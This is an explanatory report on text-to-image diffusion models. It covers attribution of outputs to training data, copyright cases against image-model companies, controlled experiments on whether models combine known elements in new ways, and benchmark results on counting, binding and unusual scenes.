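*GUDA* (2026) estimates how much a whole group of training images, such as every image in one artistic style, influenced an output. It trains the finished model a little more so that it behaves as if the group had been missing, then measures how much worse the altered model is at accounting for the output. If it is much worse, the group probably mattered. *GUDA* identified the most influential group more reliably than methods based on visual similarity or on individual images, and it was much faster than retraining the model from scratch.

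Removing an entire style is a much bigger change than removing one of the 2,108 artists in Dai and Gifford's largest set. So an output can depend heavily on a style without depending on any one artist who works in it. The method can also rank only groups that someone has already defined, and the researchers tested it only on artistic styles and the ten categories of CIFAR-10.

*Concept-TRAK* (Park, Lai and colleagues, 2026) traces individual concepts in a picture back to training images. For a woodcut of a heron, the method would look separately for the images that taught the model about woodcuts and the ones that taught it about herons. An earlier version of the paper (2025) describes a test on colored shapes, with every red triangle left out of training. The researchers traced the concepts in the model's outputs, including combinations it hadn't seen. They counted an answer as correct if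 the images that the method ranked as most influential contained the concept in question. For a red triangle, that would mean red shapes for the color and triangles for the shape.

This could help a licensing scheme that pays a group of artists for a style. Dividing the money within the group would need another basis, such as a record of whose work the developer used. Melcher argues in Kaptur that this record must be made before training, because nobody can recover it from the finished model.

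### In court

In American copyright cases, courts generally consider whether the defendant had access to a work and whether the output is too similar to it. Kaptur reports that Dai and Gifford think a company could use attribution decay to deny access, by showing that its model would have made the same picture without the work. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that the study gives reason to expect attribution to fail for the models that matter, so courts will need other ways to assess copying. None of the three main cases about image models has depended on this argument so far.

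The court has yet to make the main decisions in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the artists' case against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that on September 28, 2026, Judge William Orrick granted the artists' request for a later schedule. The hearing, now set for September 29, 2027, will cover whether the artists can sue on behalf of a larger class and whether the judge can decide any of the issues without a trial.

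Getty Images, the photo agency, sued Stability AI in Britain. Mills (2026), in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*, reports that the High Court held the company liable for trademark infringement in the model's outputs. Early versions of Stable Diffusion had sometimes reproduced Getty's watermarks. On copyright, the court ruled in November 2025 that the model was not itself an infringing copy, because its weights don't store the photographs. Getty obtained permission to appeal the copyright ruling. The ruling interprets a British statute, but it is close to the opposite of what the American artists claim in their complaint, that the model contains compressed copies of its training images.

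Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in 2025, and Warner Bros. is now part of the litigation. Their complaint concerns recognizable characters, so attribution decay would do little to help Midjourney, because a model doesn't draw Darth Vader by coincidence, whichever file it learned him from. Midjourney has tried to narrow the case using a Supreme Court decision from March 2026 that limited when internet providers are liable for their customers' infringement. According to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*, the studios reply that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their own use of AI, though less than Midjourney wanted.

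Most illustrators don't own a character as famous as Darth Vader, so they may do better to argue that training on their work is unfair because the resulting pictures flood the market and drive down fees, whether or not any picture resembles theirs. Two federal judges in California disagreed about this argument in June 2025, in cases about books. Judge William Alsup rejected it, reasoning that copyright doesn't protect authors from competition. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that such flooding would often decide whether training is lawful, but he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not made the argument or gathered evidence for it.

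## Whether models can combine known elements in ways they were not shown

A good picture of a heron pouring tea from a commercial model proves little about new combinations, because the training set may have contained one and outsiders can't check. Failures are also hard to interpret. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), Okawa, Lubana and colleagues show that Stable Diffusion 2.1 could recolor lizards and goldfish, but when the prompt asked for a colored panda, it tended to change the background or lighting instead. They suspect that the model had never seen pandas in other colors, but they couldn't confirm this.

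Researchers who want a clear answer therefore train models from scratch on pictures whose contents they control.

### Holding out combinations

To test this, researchers can use a grid with four shapes down the side and eight colors across the top, where each of the 32 cells is a combination such as a green triangle. They draw pictures for some of the cells, train a model on those, and then ask it for the cells they held out. Every shape and color has to appear somewhere in training, because otherwise the model would have to produce elements it had never seen. Most of these experiments also replace captions with codes that state the shape and color directly, so that a text encoder can't misrepresent the request. A program then checks whether each output has the right shape and color.

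Okawa and colleagues varied shape (circle or triangle), color (red or blue) and size (large or small). Their basic training set had four of the eight possible combinations: a large red circle and three variants that each changed one property. Of the four combinations left out, three differ from the nearest training combination in one property, and the small blue triangle differs in two.

The model learned to draw all of the combinations, which Okawa and colleagues believe was the first perfect result of this kind for images. The artists who sued Stability AI were therefore wrong if they meant that no diffusion model can combine things it has only seen separately.

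The model learned to draw the combinations closest to the training set first. It got rough shapes and sizes right by the 4th pass through the training pictures, but it drew nearly everything in red, the most common color, until about the 10th. Around the 20th pass, it began drawing blue in the combinations one change away from the training set. The small blue triangle appeared quite suddenly around the 40th.

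### Why the ability appears suddenly

A picture of a small blue triangle is right only if the shape, the color and the size are all right, so the three success rates multiply:

chance that all are right = chance of right shape × chance of right color × chance of right size

If a model gets each of three properties right 80 percent of the time, it gets all three right only 51 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 90 percent each, the result is 73 percent, and at 95 percent it is 86. A single weak property also keeps the combined score low, as happened with the small blue triangle until accuracy on color caught up with accuracy on size and shape.

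Okawa and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of learning. Suppose that a network needs n separate abilities, and that it has a fixed chance p of acquiring each one at every training step. The chance that it has all of them by step t is

(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ

With p set at 5 percent (a number chosen for illustration), the formula gives:

| Step | One ability | Three abilities | Six abilities |
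| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 40% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 64% | 26% | 7% |
| 40 | 87% | 66% | 44% |
| 60 | 95% | 87% | 75% |

The more abilities a task needs, the longer a model shows little progress on it before improving, but this delay grows slowly. Reaching a 90 percent chance of success takes 45 steps for a task that needs one ability, 66 for three and 79 for six. With more training, a model can therefore learn complicated combinations fairly soon after simple ones.

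The multiplication also affects what a trained model produces. A model that meets each of ten requirements in an art director's brief 95 percent of the time will meet all ten in about 60 percent of its pictures, if the failures are independent.

Some training sets led the model to link properties that should have been independent. In one set, one value of a property appeared only on small blue triangles. The model then drew a small triangle whenever the code contained that value, even when the rest of the code specified a circle. Further training on one of the missing combinations didn't fix this, and in two of three attempts the model lost abilities it already had. Similarly, if a woodcut style appeared only in pictures of ships, a model might put a ship in every woodcut.

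Okawa and colleagues repeated the main experiment on photographs of celebrities, using gender, smiling and hair color as the properties. The order held with one exception. In the more distant combinations, the model learned to generate men, who were rarer in the data, later than women.

### Local rules before global ones

Color, shape and size form a flat list, but the elements of a real picture are nested. Barbs make up a feather, feathers make up a wing, and the wing is part of a heron, which must relate sensibly to the teapot. Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) studied nesting with an artificial grammar in *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained*.

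Favero and colleagues tested diffusion models on strings of symbols built by rules. In one version, a symbol at the top expands into a pair of symbols, each of those expands into another pair, and so on for five levels, which gives a string of 32 visible symbols. Any of three equivalent pairs can be used at each expansion, so the rules allow about ten quadrillion different strings. They trained the models on some of these strings and checked how many outputs obeyed the rules at each level.

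The models learned the rules for neighboring symbols first and the rules that tie the whole string together last. According to the theory, the number of examples needed grows as

mˡ⁺¹

where m is the number of ways to write each symbol and l is the level. With three ways, every further level takes about three times as many examples. By the full formula, the top level of this grammar needs something like 14,000, a minute fraction of the strings that the rules allow. Models trained on fewer made strings that were correct in short stretches and incoherent overall.

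The proposed mechanism is that the network groups pieces that appear in similar surroundings. If two pairs of symbols tend to have the same neighbors, the network can treat them as interchangeable. Distant parts of a string are only weakly correlated, so the network needs more data to detect the connection.

Favero and colleagues found the same order on ImageNet photographs. Early in training, the model produced patterns of texture, then broad areas of color. After 10,000 steps it produced object-like parts that didn't fit together. It produced coherent scenes only near the end, at around 100,000 steps. This is the reverse of how a finished model makes a single picture, where the layout comes first and the detail last.

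Relations between subjects are likely to be the last thing a model gets right and to require the most training data. This matters for illustration, which usually conveys an idea through its subjects, such as a heron and a teapot, and the gesture between them.

### More kinds of picture, or more pictures

A developer who wants a model to combine elements better could collect more pictures of combinations already in its training data, or pictures of new combinations. The Visual Generative Lab at Princeton was built to answer questions such as which helps more. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use it in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* to draw simple shapes with a program, train diffusion models on them from scratch, and measure the outputs with geometric rules. It covers six properties, which they call skills: size, position, rotation, count, color and shape.

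For the main comparison, the researchers trained models on 8, 16 or 24 of the 32 possible combinations of four shapes and eight colors. They fixed the total at 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images, so adding combinations meant fewer pictures of each. Accuracy on the held-out combinations rose with the number of combinations in training, but adding more pictures of the same combinations did not consistently improve it. With 10,000 images spread over 24 combinations, every picture the model generated of a held-out combination had the right shape and color.

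A further experiment, with up to eight shapes and sixteen colors, suggests that a model's success with new combinations depends on how many colors each shape appeared in during training. When each shape appeared in two colors on average, the model got about 40 percent of the held-out combinations right. With four colors, it got between 59 and 100 percent right, and with six or more it always got 100 percent.

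Most other pairs of skills improved in the same way. When the model had to combine color with count, for example, its counting accuracy rose from 38 percent with a quarter of the combinations in training to 97 percent with three quarters. The number of images also grew in these experiments, so they are weaker evidence that variety matters more than volume. Combining shape with count never worked. Even with three quarters of the combinations in training, only 10 percent of the pictures passed the shape check, mostly because neighboring objects merged.

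### Two things that never met

A colored triangle is one object, but the artists' complaint was about a dog, a cap and an ice cream in the same picture. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) argue that the earlier successes mostly came from scenes with a single object and smoothly varying colors, which gave the models unusually dense coverage. They trained models on 10,000 to 100,000 scenes with several objects, withholding more and more of a ten-by-ten grid of combinations from training.

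Accuracy on the held-out cells fell as the number of held-out cells grew. More data helped but didn't close the gap. The three kinds of combination they tried were unequally hard:

- Pairing the colors of a sphere and a cube was the easiest, and the errors were near misses, such as purple drifting toward red or blue.
- Pairing a color with a number of objects was harder, and the model was typically off by one.
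- Pairing a color with the direction of one sphere from another was the hardest. The errors had no clear pattern, which suggests that the model had not separated direction from color at all.

The next experiment used ten kinds of realistic object, two to a scene, with varying camera distances and objects partly hiding each other. When asked for a pair that had never appeared together in training, the model often drew only one object or got the second one wrong. Of all these experiments, this is about the closest to the heron and the teapot, and its results are the least encouraging.

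The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In a ten-by-ten grid with eight of the ten diagonals missing, each value has only two partners in training, the level at which Sethi and colleagues also found that models failed. The result with realistic objects may be due more to how few partners each one had than to the objects themselves.

Some combinations also depend on how their parts interact. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a peacock eating rice. Someone who has never seen this can imagine it from a chicken eating rice, because both birds have beaks that touch the rice in much the same way. The paper proves, for an idealized model of how pictures come about, that a new combination can be generated if each small interaction in it has occurred in some training example. The examples can be different, so a picture of a chicken can supply the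 pecking and one of an ordinary peacock the tail.

By this reasoning, a heron standing next to a teapot should be easier than a heron pouring from one. Pouring requires something like a wing or a beak gripping a handle, which the training set may supply if it has parrots holding cups or cartoon geese with umbrellas. But the theorem assumes that the network has learned the right small parts, and the experiments above show that it often hasn't.

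### Continuous and discrete training

*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) compares a diffusion transformer, DiT, with MaskGIT, which is not a diffusion model. MaskGIT converts a picture into codes from a fixed list, hides some of them and learns to predict the missing ones. The codes are only labels in this kind of training, so if the correct code stands for a patch of red, predicting a slightly darker red counts as no closer than predicting sky.

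Researchers trained two image models, DiT and MaskGIT, on celebrity photographs showing four combinations of gender, hair color and smile, then had them generate the remaining combinations. DiT produced a convincing image of an unsmiling man with blond hair, but MaskGIT's version was badly distorted.

DiT and MaskGIT differ in several ways, so Farid and colleagues changed one thing at a time, using simple shapes. Converting the picture to codes beforehand made no lasting difference to DiT. A model that hid parts of the picture, as MaskGIT does, but learned by removing noise also combined elements well. The large improvement came when a MaskGIT-like model predicted continuous numbers instead of choosing a code, even without denoising. Adding a continuous goal to MaskGIT's own training recovered part of the ability. Farid and colleagues say they can only speculate about why.

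In a test on driving videos, left and right turns at one time of day were left out of the training data. The continuous model did considerably better on these than the discrete one, though neither was very accurate.

If this result holds at scale, a purely autoregressive generator, which picks codes one after another, should be worse at new combinations than a diffusion model. Farid and colleagues saw the same weakness when their discrete model worked in that order. But nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4o's image generator predicts codes throughout, and a huge and varied training set might make up for this weakness.

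They also tested the labels, and this result probably matters more for ordinary text-to-image models. When they randomly left each property out of the label 10 percent of the time, DiT typically failed on some of the unseen combinations, even though the requests at test time were complete. Coarse labels ("red" instead of the exact hue) also made it less reliable, and the two faults together did the most damage. Web captions have both faults, and Elgammal complained that they rarely describe what a picture looks like. Developers can write fuller captions, so some of the failures of early models may be due more to their captions than to diffusion.

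### Recovering a combination from one example

In *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe a method for cases where a trained model fails on a combination but a single picture of it is available. The method uses that picture without needing a description of what it shows.

Their method adds noise to the picture and then follows the model's score uphill to the nearest peak of probability. Doing this at several noise levels gives a set of clean prototype images, some close to the original and others more generic. The program picks the prototypes that together best account for the picture and weights them separately at each pixel, so one may supply the digit and another the background. The blend then replaces the captioned prediction in the guidance formula. In an optional last step, the researchers fine-tune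 the model on pictures made this way.

One test used handwritten digits in colored ink on colored backgrounds, with 40 of the 160 combinations absent from training. Outputs were compared with real images of the same combination and given an F1 score out of 100, which rewards both realism and variety. The fine-tuned model scored 76, while using the most similar combinations from training instead scored between 5 and 7.

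On celebrity faces with 23 held-out combinations of features, the fine-tuned version scored only 25. Making noisy variations of the example picture scored 20, and the blend without fine-tuning scored 16. The blend's faces were realistic and had the right features but showed little of the variety among real people.

So a model can contain the parts of a missing combination even when it has no label that calls them up. This has limited practical use, because someone must already have a picture of the heron pouring tea. An illustrator who had drawn one could perhaps ask the model for others, but the method has been tested only on small images. Wang and colleagues say that learning elements the model has never seen remains an open problem.

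### Outside the range of the training set

In the Visual Generative Lab, new elements are values beyond the training range, such as a larger circle or a higher count. Sethi and colleagues trained a separate model on 10,000 images for each of four skills, then tested each model inside and outside that range. The last column gives the standard deviation between training runs, in percentage points.

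| Skill | Range in training | Tested outside the range | Unseen values inside the range | Values outside the range | Spread between runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size | Radius 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels | 96.8% | 51.5% | 7.5 |
| Position | Up to 18 pixels from the center, across and down | 4.6 or 5.8 pixels farther out | 97.4% | 29.7% | 16.8 |
| Rotation | 45° to 315° | The remaining angles | 100% | 68.0% | 28.9 |
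| Count | 2 to 7 objects | 0, 1, 8 and 9 objects | Not applicable | 52.5% | 34.5 |

The models filled gaps in the training range almost perfectly but did poorly outside it. They still got the size right up to about four pixels above the range and two below. Beyond that, the large circles turned squarish. Circles that should have been far from the center ended up just outside the training range, sometimes with a stray fragment beside them.

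The models did more than use the nearest value from training, which would have scored 7 percent on size, 11 percent on rotation and zero on the other two. But the models' four scores aren't a ranking of difficulty, because some tests went much farther outside the training range than others. The models got size right every time when it was outside the range by up to a sixth of the range's width.

The results varied surprisingly from run to run. For rotation, Sethi and colleagues trained ten models with the same data and settings, changing only their random starting points. Four drew almost every unseen angle correctly, three had middling errors, and three failed badly near 0°, where one of them drew X-shaped blobs instead of arrows. All ten did equally well inside the training range, so telling them apart required testing outside it. For count, one of three runs failed on everything except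 zero. Any claim about new elements that rests on one trained model is therefore suspect.

Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images didn't extend the range for any of the four skills. Sethi and colleagues tried stronger guidance only on size, where it added at most two pixels. A model about fourteen times larger did better on average with position and count but not with size or rotation. A U-Net did better than the transformer at count (80 percent) but far worse at rotation (11 percent).

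Sethi and colleagues also checked whether one request outside the range lowers accuracy on the others. It mostly doesn't, which gives some support to multiplying the success rates as if failures were independent. Position is the exception. When a model that handled four skills at once received a position outside its range, shape accuracy fell from 100 to 32 percent, even though the requested shapes were familiar. Color accuracy was unaffected.

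### Eight released models

Sethi and colleagues put similar requests to eight released text-to-image models, with prompts for plain red circles or arrows on white. Count and position had to be exact. A size passed if it was within 25 percent of the request, and an angle if it was within 22.5 degrees. These are the results for four of the eight, rounded to whole percentages:

| Model | Position | Rotation | Count | Size |
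| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.2 klein | 89% | 74% | 58% | 17% |
| Shuttle 3 | 61% | 32% | 49% | 17% |
| FLUX.1 Krea | 32% | 36% | 41% | 20% |
| PixArt-α | 11% | 14% | 32% | 32% |

FLUX.2 klein, a 2026 model from Black Forest Labs, was by far the best of the eight models at position and rotation. None of the eight did better than chance on size. When a prompt asked for a circle wider by 10 percent of the frame, the circles grew by less than 1 percent of the frame.

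These models can't be failing because the elements are new, since they must have seen circles of every size. More likely, they haven't learned to connect a stated size with a size on the page. An experiment by Sethi and colleagues on their own models supports this explanation. When they replaced the numerical code for size with a sentence passed through a text encoder, accuracy on unseen sizes inside the training range dropped from 97 percent to 13, though they ran this only once. If an illustrator can't get a model to make the teapot a third smaller, the problem may be the wording rather than what the model can draw. Larger commercial systems, some of which plan a picture before drawing it, need their own tests.

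### Do these results apply to large models?

Experiments with colored triangles may be weak evidence about the models illustrators compete with. Okawa and colleagues compare their models to the mice and fruit flies of neuroscience, which can suggest hypotheses about people but can't settle them. *Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (2026) reports that plain diffusion models struggle to combine concepts when the target lies outside their training data, but it limits the claim to "vanilla" models that combine concepts only when generating. It suggests that models working on compressed images might do better. The Princeton results give only mixed support for that. The compressed version did much worse at size and rotation, though at least some of the gap on size came from how coarsely it divided up the picture.

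Several experiments tested whether the limits disappear in richer settings. At the Princeton lab, textured backgrounds and a higher resolution left the overall pattern much the same. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3, a large released model, on 1,500 more realistic pictures. The model got better at placing objects but worse at counting them, even as its training error fell. These results make it less likely that the use of triangles alone explains the limits. However, none of the experiments trained a large model from scratch with combinations held out, and an outside group is unlikely to do so because of the cost.

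A large model should be better at new combinations than the small ones in these experiments, because its training set of billions of images includes herons in far more than six settings and teapots in far more than six colors. But the captions in that set are vaguer than the codes used in the experiments, and a commissioned picture has more parts that must be right at once.

### New combinations

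Controlled experiments firmly establish that diffusion models can combine known elements in new ways, so the claim that a model "can never exceed" its training images is false in general. How often a model succeeds depends mainly on how many different elements each one appeared with in training, and on whether the elements only have to appear in the same picture or also have to interact.

These results suggest a rough prediction for illustration. Drawing a known subject in a known style resembles giving a shape a new color, so a woodcut of a heron should be fairly easy for a model that has seen woodcuts of many other things. A heron pouring tea should be harder, and a heron pouring tea for three badgers, the smallest of them asleep, harder still, because each added relation makes failure more likely. But the results don't show a fixed limit on complexity, and better captions, more varied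 data and more training should all raise the success rate. Illustrators therefore can't safely rely on models continuing to fail at complex scenes.

### New elements

The evidence on new elements is much less favorable to the models. They can go slightly beyond what they saw in training, but how far depends partly on chance, and adding more of the same data doesn't help. One training run failed completely at going from seven circles to nine. Drawing the seven teapots in a row would be a larger step for a model that had never seen more than three of anything.

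For size, angle and count, the difficulty of going far beyond the training range may hardly matter in practice, because a large training set contains nearly every value a client could want. Style is the element that matters commercially, and the experiments on circles and arrows are a poor guide to it, because styles don't lie on a scale like the ones that let a network go slightly beyond the sizes and angles it was trained on.

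## How well current image systems draw unusual scenes from a prompt

The experiments with held-out combinations used small models. People test the products that illustrators compete against by typing a request and checking the picture. The best of these can now draw some very strange scenes, but they do much worse when a request involves an exact count, a particular viewpoint or a result that has to be worked out before it can be drawn.

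### How words reach places in the picture

The text encoder adjusts each word's vector to fit its neighbors. In "a blue heron and a red teapot", a good encoder puts some of the blueness into the vector for "heron". Cross-attention then gives each word a share of influence over each place in the half-finished picture, based on a score for how well the two match:

share of a word = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all the words

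In newer models such as *Nucleus-Image* (2026), each part of the image combines information from the prompt and the rest of the image in one joint step, but it still does so by taking a weighted average.

Suppose the heron's neck is starting to form at some spot. The table uses invented scores to compare an encoder that has tied the colors to the nouns with one that hasn't.

| Word | Score, colors not tied | Share | Score, colors tied | Share |
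| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| heron | 3 | 56% | 3 | 48% |
| blue | 2 | 21% | 3 | 48% |
| red | 2 | 21% | 0 | 2% |
| teapot | 0 | 3% | 0 | 2% |

When a prompt asks for a blue heron and a red teapot, nothing in the formula links each color to its noun. If the word vectors don't carry that link, red influences the heron's neck as much as blue does, and the heron may come out red or the teapot blue. Researchers call this an attribute binding failure.

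Objects can merge for a similar reason. If the prompt is "a heron and a stork", both words match the same vague tall shape in the early noise. Both may then influence that region, producing a single bird with features of each, or one word may dominate, so that the other bird never appears. Early denoising fixes the layout, so there is no space left for a missing bird in later steps.

Image models can draw the wrong number of objects because "twelve" is encoded as a vector like any other word. That vector can influence any number of places in the image at once, and nothing counts the objects. Models can also confuse relations between objects, which depend on word order. "A heron riding a badger" and "a badger riding a heron" contain the same words, so if the text encoder records their order weakly, the image network will probably draw whichever arrangement was more common in its training set.

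Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, point out that the usual diffusion and autoregressive designs don't explicitly represent rules such as "exactly four objects". Such rules have to emerge from a learned, continuous mapping between text and pixels. They think this is why counting objects and binding attributes to the right ones stay hard at any scale, while color palette and overall composition are easier.

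*Structural Self-Teaching for Compositional Generation in Unified Multimodal Models* (Park and Han, 2026) suggests that models that can both read and draw pictures can match phrases to places in an image but don't use this ability when drawing. Park and Han gave such models finished pictures that satisfied a prompt, and the models' attention maps located the phrases about as well when the prompt specified ten facts as when it specified three. When the same models had to draw from the prompts, their scores fell to nearly zero on the densest ones. The comparison is loose, because reading a correct picture is easier than making one. Park and Han then used the maps as a teaching signal, training each phrase's region to resemble its own object and no other. On one model, BLIP-3o 4B, this raised the score from 11.8 to 16.1 out of 100, compared with 13.0 after ordinary extra training on the same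 data, so most of the problem remained.

### A horse riding an astronaut

In 2022, "a horse riding an astronaut" became a favorite example of a reversed relation, because image generators kept putting the astronaut on the horse. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, posted a harder version in April. Someone had asked ChatGPT Images 2.0 for a horse riding an astronaut who rides a pelican that rides a bicycle. The picture has all four in the right order, though the astronaut's toes grip in an unrealistic way.

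A success rate can't be estimated from one posted picture. The original phrase was famous by then, so OpenAI's training set may well contain horses riding astronauts, though it is less likely to contain the whole stack.

Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) provide better evidence in *GenOlympiad*. They wanted prompts that the best models get wrong, and they kept notes on some they rejected as too easy. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, the model behind Images 2.0, had correctly drawn a bathroom mirror that swaps the left-to-right order of the things in front of it, which a real mirror doesn't do. It had also drawn a still life with eight relations, including a phone leaning against an orange bottle and a pink eraser inside a white bowl. The still life prompt specifies exactly eight objects but names ten, so the marking can't have been very strict. These notes also seem to record single trials. Still, a model that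 can draw that still life should usually be able to draw a heron, a teapot and three badgers, provided the badgers are only sitting.

### GenEval

The best-known test of these abilities is GenEval, released in 2023. It uses an object detector to check whether pictures match simple prompts, such as ones that specify which objects appear, their colors and positions, and small numbers of them. Hu and colleagues report that scores have risen from 0.61 when GenEval appeared to about 0.90 for recent models. These scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates the best models.

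Its successor, GenEval 2, splits each prompt into three to ten separate facts. The main score is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores for the facts and takes a root, so a single miss sharply lowers the score for the whole prompt. *Look Back to Move Forward* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 44.6 out of 100 for Google's Nano Banana and 63.4 for Nano Banana 2.

### 801 hard prompts

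*GenOlympiad*, from October 2026, goes further, with 801 tasks that cover nine abilities and prompts that average 199 words. Hu and colleagues, at the Australian National University and the design-software company Canva, had an AI model brainstorm about 1,600 tasks from examples they wrote themselves, then filtered the results.

One prompt requires 23 dice that add up to 131. All sixes would make 138, so at least 16 of the dice must show a six, which hardly any photograph of dice would. The marking goes in steps:

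- A vision model answers easy questions, such as whether the picture shows many dice with their top faces visible. If any answer is no, the picture gets zero.
- For 557 of the tasks, the vision model then marks its evidence on the picture, in this case a box around each die. It checks whether each box really contains a die, and tries again if not.
- An ordinary program counts the boxes and adds up the numbers.

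A picture passes the strict score only if it meets every hard requirement (2.2 per prompt on average). The relaxed score gives partial credit. If the vision model can't find the evidence after several tries, the program drops that task for that image model instead of giving it zero. This happens more often with weak image models, so their scores are probably slightly too high.

Across 365 questions, the marking agreed with the judgment of 41 paid annotators 95 percent of the time. On 117 questions that needed the evidence marked, the vision model agreed with people 68 percent of the time when it simply answered, and 91 percent when it drew boxes and lines first.

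The table gives strict scores out of 100. The last two columns show setups in which a language model does part of the work.

| Ability | Example | Nano Banana Pro | GPT-Image-2.5 | GPT-Image-2.5, prompt rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra, writing code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | Twelve lines of rhyme, all ending in "-ation" | 41.5 | 30.4 | 62.2 | 65.4 |
| Hidden calculation | 23 dice that add up to 131 | 38.1 | 6.5 | 55.8 | 58.4 |
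| Against common sense | The losing team celebrates | 27.8 | 23.0 | 33.0 | 38.4 |
| Symbols | A molecule drawn from its chemical code | 25.6 | 20.5 | 30.4 | 45.5 |
| Long-range consistency | A character's hat and rings match across comic panels | 24.4 | 9.8 | 27.2 | 30.0 |
| Quantity and precision | An exact reading on a ruler | 17.1 | 13.2 | 24.3 | 40.8 |
| Physics | Water jets from different heights land in the right places | 13.1 | 8.1 | 25.0 | 25.6 |
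| Space and 3D | A drawing in three-point perspective | 11.2 | 18.4 | 12.5 | 26.7 |
| World knowledge | The right national flags | 10.5 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 27.5 |
| All tasks | | 23.9 | 14.9 | 33.0 | 40.5 |

Google's Nano Banana Pro scored highest of the dedicated image models, with 23.9 (40.0 on the relaxed score). ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro got 15.1, and GPT-Image-2.5, which OpenAI released in September, got 14.9. FLUX.2 dev, the strongest open model, got 3.5.

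These numbers are low partly because Hu and colleagues ran the candidate prompts through five models and kept the ones the models did badly on. A score of 23.9 therefore doesn't mean that Nano Banana Pro fails three ordinary requests in four, and the researchers say the scores don't describe easy prompts. The prompts may also be a little unfair to OpenAI, because the hand-written examples targeted the failures of GPT-Image-2, and its successor probably shares some of them.

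Abdoli and colleagues, who work for the data company Perle, got very different scores with milder prompts. They used the 48 most complicated captions from a collection of about 7,000 photographs. The top two models were Nano Banana Pro, which scored 84.8 out of 100, and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2, which scored 82.3, both with partial credit. A Google model did the final marking, which is a possible source of bias because Nano Banana Pro is also a Google model. Both models lost points mainly on miscounted objects and broken geometry. The captions describe things people had already photographed, such as a mailbox shaped like a car. An illustrator's typical brief is probably stranger than these captions and much less exacting than *GenOlympiad*.

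### Scenes that contradict common sense

The ability closest to "unusual scenes" covers prompts that go against what people expect. In one such prompt, a results board at an amateur football ground shows that the Swifts drew 1–1 with the Otters, and the Otters then beat the Badgers 2–0. The captain of the bottom club must stand with both arms raised in victory, and three substitutes of the top club must sit with their heads in their hands. The prompt doesn't say which club is top or bottom, so the system has to work out from the results that the Badgers, in purple, are last. Image models tend to draw the winners celebrating instead.

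Nano Banana Pro scored 27.8 on these prompts, Seedream 5.0 Pro 24.1 and GPT-Image-2.5 23.0. OpenAI's models have improved from 7.0 for GPT-Image-1 to 10.1, 14.0 and then 23.0.

The models' bias toward familiar pictures, which also led them to put the astronaut on the horse, probably explains some of the failures. But the football prompt also involves league arithmetic and shirt colors, and a model could fail on either. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that drew by writing code, scored only 38.4, even though it used no image network that could bias the scene toward a more familiar one. Because these prompts mix several kinds of difficulty, 27.8 is a poor estimate of how often a model can draw an unusual scene.

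### Having a language model rewrite the prompt

Hu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, rewrite each prompt before GPT-Image-2.5 drew it. GPT-Image-2.5's strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0, well above Nano Banana Pro's, with no change to the image model.

Most of the gain came in hidden calculation (6.5 to 55.8) and text (30.4 to 62.2). For the dice, a rewriter can work out that twenty-one sixes, a two and a three will do, and add this to the prompt. GPT-Image-2.5 could evidently draw many of these pictures once the rewriter had worked out what should be in them. But the rewriter has to be good at reasoning. PromptEnhancer-32B, a smaller model trained specifically to rewrite prompts, left the score almost unchanged at 15.1.

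Rewriting the prompts didn't help with spatial and 3D reasoning. The strict score fell from 18.4 to 12.5, but that drop may be chance, because two runs of GPT-Image-2.5 on the same prompts differed by as much as 7 points on a single ability. The relaxed score barely changed, from 34.6 to 34.3. A likely reason is that a viewpoint is hard to put into words. Even a longer description of three-point perspective doesn't specify the position of each edge.

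### Number words past ten

*Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, November 2026), a study of counting, shows more precisely where image models stop following the prompt. Yue and Vance asked five open models for photographs of everyday objects, keeping the starting noise fixed for each object and changing only the number in the prompt. People who hadn't seen the prompts counted the objects in 3,088 of the pictures.

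Models rarely draw the exact number of objects requested when it is above ten, so Yue and Vance also used a more lenient measure. They generated pairs of images from the same noise but with different requested counts, and checked how often the larger request produced more objects. A model would score about 50 percent if the requested number had no effect, and 72 to 80 percent for requests between 12 and 25 if its counts followed the requested number but missed by a fair margin.

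| Model | Larger request gives more, 2 to 8 objects | Larger request gives more, 12 to 25 objects | Exactly right, 12 to 30 objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLUX.1-dev | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 80% | 57% | 4% |
| SDXL | 89% | 65% | 3% |
| FLUX.2 klein | 89% | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | 99% | 78% | 21% |

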